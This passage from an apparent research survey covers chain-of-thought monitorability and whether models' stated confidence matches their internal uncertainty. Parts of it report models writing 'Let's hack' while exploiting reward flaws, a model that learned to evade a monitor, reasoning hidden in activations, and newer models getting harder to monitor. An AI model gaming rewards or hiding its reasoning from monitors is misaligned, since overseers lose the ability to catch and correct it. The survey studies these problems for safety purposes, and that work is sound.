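These cases don't show how often each kind of reasoning occurs. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The graphs also describe a more interpretable replacement model that only approximately reproduces the original model's activations. Interventions on Claude itself, such as swapping Texas for California, are better evidence than the graphs.

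### When the answer is settled

Claude Opus 4.6 apparently worked out 491 before its rigged tool returned 492, so a model can settle on an answer early in its response. To find out how common this is, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a reasoning model's final answer from an unfinished chain-of-thought:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicts the answer from the activations so far.
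- The researchers cut the reasoning off and force the model to answer, as in the truncation tests of 2023.
- A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the answer it points to, or replies "N/A" if the text has not yet indicated one.

If the first two methods can predict the answer much earlier than the third, the model has information about its answer that it hasn't yet written. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative in such cases. Their probe pools activations from many tokens, because ordinary probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance.

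The experiments used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a corrected version of MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates.

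To put a number on the difference, the researchers divided each text into segments of 5% and compared how fast the methods' accuracy rose in each:

$$|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}|$$

The average is near 0 when each new stretch of text adds as much to the reader's accuracy as to the probe's. The researchers also calculated this average for forced answers.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
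|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose values on the hard questions are more than half its values on the easy ones. The measure also compares only slopes, so a probe that stayed ahead of the reader by a constant margin would score 0, even though the text lagged behind the activations throughout.

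One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Another question was about the output of a line of Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

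A probe can predict the final answer early even if the model hasn't settled on an answer. On easy questions the final answer is usually correct, so a probe could do well by detecting any representation of the correct answer. The forced answers help because they show that the model would often give the same answer if stopped. Boppana and colleagues also simulated stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Most of the text after that point made little difference to accuracy, though it may have served as a check on an answer that was usually right.

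In smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, the probe was less accurate at the beginning of the reasoning. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The same MMLU question can therefore require written reasoning from one model and none from another. This fits the finding of Lanham and colleagues that larger models often rely less on their written reasoning.

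The researchers also examined steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. If these steps were only for show, they should be just as common when the probe is confident throughout. They made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish, compared with 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps are genuine when they occur. The figures suggest only that many of them are, because some still appeared in the confident responses. The timing was also inconsistent across models and benchmarks. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this was not so on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the shift.

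Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning to what training rewards. Relevant and accurate text tends to help a model reach the right answer, so reinforcement learning encourages it. Training does not reward the model in the same way for keeping the text short or for stating a conclusion as soon as the model reaches it.

### Hints that need working out

If models reveal more when they have to reason in writing, they should reveal hints that they can't use silently. METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by rerunning hint tests with more complex hints. The questions were too hard to answer without the hint, so a right answer indicated that the model had used it. A model can copy a simple hint, such as "the answer is B", in one pass, but it may have to write out its work if the hint gives the answer's position as the result of a long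 calculation.

METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* says that when a model needed its chain-of-thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. The low scores for simple hints are therefore a poor guide to what a model would reveal about a plan it had to work out in writing.

METR set a lower standard than the earlier hint tests. It asked whether a monitor could tell that the model was using the clue, so the text could pass even if it misdescribed the clue's influence or was inaccurate about other things. METR defends this choice by comparing the chain-of-thought to a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than a narrative about the model's reasoning. A scratchpad can show what someone is working on without explaining why.

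### Incomplete explanation, useful evidence

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that unfaithful reasoning is systematic rather than occasional. One reason it gives is that a transformer distributes its processing over many components at once, while the text presents a sequence of steps. Claude's use of two paths to add 36 and 59 is a small example. According to the paper, unfaithfulness is most common with biased prompts, complex multi-step reasoning and predetermined answers.

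Korbak and colleagues agree that the text is an incomplete representation of the model's reasoning, but argue that it can still be useful for catching misbehaviour. They report that models which exploit flaws in their reward or manipulate data often write that they are doing so, in plain phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

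*CoT Is Not Explainability* lists complex reasoning among the conditions for unfaithfulness, whereas Korbak and colleagues expect such reasoning to be more revealing because the model needs to write it out. Both claims can be true. A chain of 200 sentences is more likely than a short one to omit something or include a false step, but it is also more likely to contain something the model needed, and a monitor may have to find only one incriminating sentence.

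The objections in *CoT Is Not Explainability* are decisive for someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application, unless another test supports the stated reason. The decision may take few steps, and the stated reason could be inaccurate, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. The case for monitoring the reasoning text is stronger when the danger comes from a long plan. Even then, Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They also warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations.

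### What models can do without writing

The argument from necessity applies only to tasks the model can't complete without writing out intermediate steps. If the hypothetical model could do ten dependent steps in a pass instead of three, it would no longer need to write 34, 26 and 20. It might still write them, but they could now report steps it had already computed. A researcher would have to intervene to tell the difference, for instance by changing 26 to 28 and checking whether the model still answers 10.

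OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain-of-thought. They do better when the base model, the network before any further training, has lower perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token over a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\log \text{perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

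where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to more than 45%. Companies pursue lower perplexity because it makes models more capable in general, so the improvement in silent reasoning is a side effect of ordinary progress.

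OpenAI found that some changes to the architecture also improve reasoning without a chain-of-thought. Korbak and colleagues had warned about an extreme case, in which models reason by feeding vectors instead of words back through the network. Such a model can extend its chain of computation without writing anything, so the limit of $L$ layers between written tokens no longer applies.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the OpenAI study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found that newer models can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out detailed steps. OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over their reasoning text. It expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but calls both measures imperfect proxies.

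Others have reported similar trends. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that when Astra came out, safety researchers said it reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is an author of both the new study and the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to measure and publish how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

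Developers can counteract some of this. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain-of-thought sometimes matched a more powerful one that wrote less. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but the extra text takes more computing power and time.

Training could also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. It uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one trained to write compressed reasoning and one that had learned to evade a monitor. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the training also made the final answer depend more on the text. Informativeness alone would not show this dependence,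 because text that only announced a settled answer would also be informative about the output.

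## Measuring whether stated confidence matches internal uncertainty

Models also state how confident they are in their answers, as a number or in words such as "probably". These statements are poorly calibrated if, for instance, only half the answers a model calls 90% certain are correct. They are unfaithful if they misrepresent the model's own confidence (its "intrinsic confidence"), as when the model sounds certain of an answer but gives a different one when asked again.

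A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without being faithful to its internal uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 60% confidence each time. On 50 of them it gives the same answer whenever researchers ask again, and 45 of those answers are right. On the other 50 it repeats its answer only 30% of the time, and 15 are right. The stated 60% is calibrated because 60 answers are correct, but it hides the difference between the two groups of questions. Conversely, if a model has learned a common misconception, repeats it in every sample and states it with certainty, its confidence is faithful but its answer is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such errors "honest mistakes" and argues that only more knowledge can remove them.

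### Calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of its answers that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model's stated confidence is 90% on 60 answers and 45 of them are correct, the gap in that bin is 0.15. If its stated confidence is 60% on another 40 answers and 22 are correct, the gap is 0.05. The ECE is then $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

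ECE cannot show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. The model that always says 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. If it said 90% for the questions it answers consistently and 30% for the others, its ECE would still be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.81. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and would improve from 0.24 to 0.15 with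 this change.

Yona, Geva and Matias found AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 in earlier studies of factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. The model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5% by filtering out less confident ones.

Recent models vary in how well they estimate their chances of being right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87.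 Its stated odds somewhat predicted which attempts would succeed (AUROC 0.714).

### Four estimates of intrinsic confidence

None of these scores measures the model's own uncertainty, which researchers have to estimate separately. The simplest estimate is the probability the model gave the tokens of its answer. This mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" each have a probability of 45%, either answer looks doubtful, even though the model names Canberra at least 90% of the time.

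Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as their estimate. This estimate depends less on how the model worded the answer, but it comes from a separate run with a different question. A model could assign a high probability to "true" for an answer it rarely gives.

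Other methods ask the original question many times. Agreement across samples is the share of new answers that do not contradict the one under test. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. In its simplest form, researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate

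$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3 times), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "I think it's Sydney" (1) | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 |

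Agreement with "Canberra" is 0.6, and the semantic entropy is

$$H = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

Without grouping the answers by meaning, the six different wordings would give an entropy of 2.45 bits, and nearly half of that would reflect phrasing rather than doubt about the city. Once grouped, the answers would have zero entropy if all ten meant the same thing.

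One measure can change while the other stays the same. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes semantic entropy as the model's uncertainty about a question, so it doesn't measure confidence in a particular answer. If the user had received "Sydney", the entropy would still be 1.30 bits, but agreement would drop to 0.3. Agreement doesn't depend on how the other answers are distributed. If the four answers other than Canberra had named four different cities, agreement would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.77 bits.

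Both require many runs and a reliable way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model can score well on a consistency measure by repeating the same wrong answer. This is a serious weakness for detecting errors, a task on which Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and dataset. The weakness matters less in a test of faithful expression, because a model that always repeats a wrong answer is confident in the relevant sense.

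### Turning hedges into a score

Researchers usually get a numerical confidence by having the model write its reasoning, then its answer, then the probability that the answer is correct. They also study verbal hedges, either by telling the model to express any uncertainty in words or by asking the question normally and checking whether it hedges.

Comparing a model's wording with its intrinsic confidence requires converting the wording to a number. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability that a reader would assign to it based only on the response. A judge model estimates this probability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on the judge model and prompt. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) inserted hedges into 300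 answers and compared the judge's scores with survey ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.21 with the 2024 scoring method and 0.67 with their own judge and prompt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used a newer judge and reached a correlation of 0.88 on short answers.

For intrinsic confidence, Yona and colleagues sample $k = 20$ more answers and count those that contradict the assertion $A$:

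$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The faithfulness of a response $R$ is then one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence over its assertions:

$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)} |\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

Suppose the model from the example above writes, "The capital of Australia is Canberra. I think it was founded in 1913, but I'm not sure." The first sentence has a decisiveness of 1.0, but the model's confidence in Canberra is 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. If the hedged sentence has a decisiveness of 0.5 and 70% of new samples agree with the date, its gap is 0.2. The average gap is 0.3, so the response scores 0.7. The model loses points both for overstating its confidence in the city and for understating its confidence in the date.

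### Why constant certainty scores 0.5

A simple average of these scores would be misleadingly high for confident models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. On easy questions that might be 0.95, even though the model has expressed no uncertainty.

Yona and colleagues therefore give every level of confidence equal weight. They sort the responses into ten bins of equal width by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, then average the bins. The result is the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. With very narrow bins it would be

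$$\text{cMFG} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{conf} = v]\,dv$$

For a model that always sounds certain, the faithfulness at confidence $v$ is $1 - |1 - v| = v$. Its score is therefore

$$\int_0^1 v\,dv = \frac{1}{2}$$

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for any model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence, and say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. This is true if the model chooses at random between complete certainty and complete doubt. If it draws its decisiveness evenly from the whole scale, the average gap is one third and the score is 0.67. A model that hedges every answer to the same degree $d$ scores

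$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

which is 0.75 when $d$ is 0.5. Putting "there's an even chance that" before every answer would therefore score 0.75 while revealing nothing about which answers are doubtful. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 is weak evidence that hedges track confidence unless the two are also correlated.

The score also becomes unreliable when some bins are empty. If a model never hedges and its internal confidence is always above 0.5, it scores 0.75 when researchers leave out the five empty bins and 0.375 when they count them as zero. Gani and colleagues found that the confidence of reasoning models often covers only a narrow range. They use a variant, cMFG\*, that averages over the range a model actually uses, so their scores are not comparable with ordinary cMFG scores.

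### Scores with and without special prompts

In 2024 Yona and colleagues tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 and never hedged. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the score in some cases, with the highest being 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set that includes many questions about obscure subjects. Adding worked examples to the same instruction lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

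Yona, Geva and Matias wrote in May 2026 that state-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They do not name the models or give data for this range, but it is close to what Liu and colleagues found in 2025 with 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without any instruction about uncertainty. Using the best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. All these averages are below 0.75, the score for uniform hedging when every bin is filled. Liu and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation across datasets between average decisiveness and average confidence for 14 of the 16 models.

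MetaFaith is a method in which GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a system prompt for the model under test. The prompt describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. This raised average scores by up to 0.24 over a simple instruction to express uncertainty, mostly without reducing accuracy. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.75. Prompts with the hedging examples but not the description raised it only to 0.68 or 0.69, so about two thirds of the gain came from giving the model hedging language.

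People preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time, which is stronger evidence that the responses are plausible than that they are faithful. The gain in cMFG is also hard to interpret, because a model could go from 0.57 to 0.75 by hedging more often without getting better at choosing where to hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models for this purpose and reports scores of 0.76 to 0.80, slightly above what uniform hedging could reach.

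Improving calibration does not necessarily improve these scores. Liu and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between cMFG and ECE. When they combined their prompts with SAR, one of the established calibration methods they tested, cMFG fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17. They conclude that such methods harm faithful expression, but bad hedging alone cannot explain scores this low. With all ten bins filled, a model that sounded certain whenever its confidence was below 0.5 and completely doubtful above that would still score about 0.25. Part of the drop must come from where the confidence values fell or from how the score treats empty bins.

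### Whether hedging words keep their meaning

These scores are based on the assumption that a hedge means what a human reader takes it to mean. A model might use "perhaps" where people would say "almost certainly", but if it did so consistently, a reader could learn the convention. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence by agreement across samples, then averaged it over all the sentences that contained a given hedge. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its value for that model and dataset would be 0.8.

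Within a dataset, these values predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the values from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Some of this increase would occur even if a model hedged carefully. If a model uses "probably" for any confidence between 0.5 and 0.9, the word's average confidence will be lower on a harder dataset, where more of the model's answers fall near the bottom of that range. For many models, the values did rise and fall with accuracy across datasets.

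Different hedges also had similar values. The standard deviation of a model's values within a dataset was on average 8% to 29% of their mean, even though the confidence of individual answers generally covered the whole scale. A reader would therefore learn little about the model's confidence from whether it wrote "likely" or "possibly".

For most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it contains. Liu and Cohan found that most models ranked hedges similarly across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more, when the absence of a hedge was counted as one of the markers. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

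Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and in all four it moved the values of different hedges closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread fell from 29% to 13%. This adds to the suspicion that such prompts make models hedge more without making their choice of words more informative.

### Agreement between samples as a yardstick

All of these results depend on treating agreement across samples as the model's intrinsic confidence. But samples are outputs too, so a mismatch with stated confidence shows that the model's outputs are inconsistent without revealing what any internal state represents. Parcalabescu and Frank raise the same objection to tests of reasoning.

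If different estimates of confidence gave the same verdict, the choice would hardly matter. Gani and colleagues compared three of them on the same reasoning texts:

- One averages the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which shows how sharply the model favours a few continuations.
- Another combines token probabilities with the model's last-layer activations and carries confidence over from earlier steps.
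- For resampling, they restart the model before a given step ten times and count how often the new continuation is consistent with the original step.

The table gives averages over five datasets for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. Faithfulness is cMFG\*.

| Estimate | DeepSeek confidence | DeepSeek faithfulness | QwQ confidence | QwQ faithfulness |
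|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Activations | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| Resampling | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

The hedges are the same in every row, so a model's faithfulness varies only with how its confidence is estimated. QwQ is less confident than DeepSeek by token probabilities, but more confident by resampling and activations. DeepSeek is more faithful by token probabilities and activations, but slightly less faithful by resampling. Gani and colleagues warn against relying on any single estimate. They still conclude that reasoning training alone does not improve faithful expression, and that prompts which help ordinary models mostly fail with reasoning models.

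Some of the disagreement may come from the scales. The token-probability estimate has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A different divisor would change every gap between confidence and decisiveness, but it would not affect a rank correlation as long as few values reached the cap.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues estimated models' confidence from agreement across samples. They left other estimates out of the main study because these had matched decisiveness poorly in preliminary experiments. Selecting an estimate for its match with decisiveness tends to make models look more faithful, so it probably doesn't explain the low scores. The mismatch may be larger than the scores suggest.

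Yona, Geva and Matias avoid part of the objection by giving confidence a behavioural meaning. They take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Whether a hedge is accurate can then be measured directly by sampling several answers and seeing how often they agree. This is the behavioural standard of faithfulness, and users can check whether a model meets it. Meeting it does not establish that the model uses an internal estimate of its uncertainty when it hedges. A model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure and still score well, a risk they acknowledge.

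Even the behavioural measure of uncertainty, agreement across repeated answers, depends on how researchers generate those answers. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, it would repeat every answer and count as fully confident. Yona and colleagues drew their extra answers at random, while Liu and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable texts, so the same model could get different confidence values in the two studies. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that both agreement and stated confidence predicted correctness better as researchers drew more samples, but agreement consistently lagged behind. When a reasoning model's stated confidence differs from its agreement across samples, the stated figure may be the better estimate of whether the answer is right.

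## How models produce confidence statements and how training changes them

A model that writes "I am 80% sure" may be using an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, or it may write 80% because people tend to give such numbers after similar questions. Sampling more answers can't separate the two explanations, so researchers change the model's activations and check whether its stated confidence changes.

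### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can express low confidence by refusing to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that control refusal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other, then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. The best "unknown" feature was active on an unfamiliar player, Wilson Brown, and on the film "20 Angry Men", while its "known" counterpart was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

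Amplifying the unknown feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Amplifying the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors they were added to, so these experiments don't show what the features do at normal strength. Removing the unknown direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer, which is better evidence of what the feature normally does. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

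In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group, so the model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for the invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

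This mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude confidently named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not retrieve one of his papers.

### A direction for hedging

Hedged answers lie between refusal and flat assertion. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, told three small open models to hedge when unsure, and had a judge model score the doubt each answer expressed. At each layer they took the average activation at the end of questions that got doubtful answers, and subtracted the average for questions that got confident ones:

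$$r = \bar h_{\text{uncertain}} - \bar h_{\text{certain}}$$

Adding $r$ to the residual stream made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

If a model's hedges came from its uncertainty about facts, the doubt it expresses should rise and fall with semantic entropy, a measure of how much its sampled answers differ in meaning. On three sets of factual questions, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.59 (TriviaQA), 0.38 (NQ-Open) and 0.05 (PopQA). The PopQA figure is low partly because the model declined every time on 31% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% in the other two sets. When a model always declines, its answers all mean the same thing, so the entropy is zero even though the expressed doubt is at its maximum. Habit may explain some of the remaining mismatch, since Liu and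 Cohan found that the same hedge goes with different levels of confidence on different tasks. They also found that larger models' hedges form several clusters, so these models seem to distinguish at least a few coarse levels of doubt.

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to revise answers that a detector flagged as probably wrong, adding more of it when the gap by which semantic uncertainty exceeded expressed uncertainty was larger. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% of responses to 22.3% on average, while correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Only about a third of the drop in confident wrong answers came from hedging wrong answers. The rest came from the model giving fewer wrong answers, mainly because refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

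On NQ-Open, the hedging direction reduced confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors of the same size reduced them only to 35.2%, so the direction clearly mattered. On TriviaQA, the hedging direction reduced them from 23.3% to 19.0% and random vectors reduced them to 20.1%, so most of the benefit there came from disturbing the model at all.

### Changing the stated number

The same approach works on percentages. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models to rate their chance of solving a problem without solving it. They repeated each question with 11 notes that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. This table gives the average stated confidence on MATH, a set of mathematics problems,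 when they subtracted the resulting direction, made no change or added the direction.

| Model | Subtracted | Unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

These effects are large, but the direction came from notes that told the model how confident to be. It could therefore represent an instruction to write a high number, in which case steering would switch on a habit of phrasing. The absolute levels are also doubtful, because Llama's average on MMLU without steering was 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another.

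A better test is to transplant activations that arise naturally. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They gave the model a TriviaQA question, its own short answer, and then a request to rate its confidence. The two tokens that mattered were the line break straight after the answer and the colon after which the model writes its rating. A transformer processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating.

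Kumaran and colleagues took the activation at the line break from a question the model had rated with low confidence and inserted it at the line break of a question rated with high confidence. The second question's rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the change was not just the result of inserting content from another question. Blocking attention between tokens suggested that information about confidence moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the line break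 had no effect, possibly because the information passed through the tokens in between.

The stated confidence therefore depends on something the model computes before it is asked for a rating. This could still be a crude cue, such as how obscure the subject sounds, since a swap would transfer that too. Changing activations at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating, even though the model had processed the whole question by then. This counts against a cue from the question alone, but a cue based on how unusual the answer looks remains possible.

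The signal also contains more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Still, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than average token probability did (0.75). The swap results also held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although disrupting the line break alone had little effect there. The model's reasoning text seems to hold copies of the same information.

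### Whether models act on their confidence

Stated confidence appears to be more than a manner of speaking, because it can help predict a model's other choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Confidence ratings collected in a separate run helped predict which questions each model would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities and question difficulty.

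They also steered Gemma 3 27B along a "confidence" direction. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence than the size of the effect suggests. They built the direction by contrasting questions according to how strongly the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so adding it should reduce abstention whether or not it represents confidence. An analysis that attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence has a similar problem, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstain option.

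### An accurate signal that the number ignores

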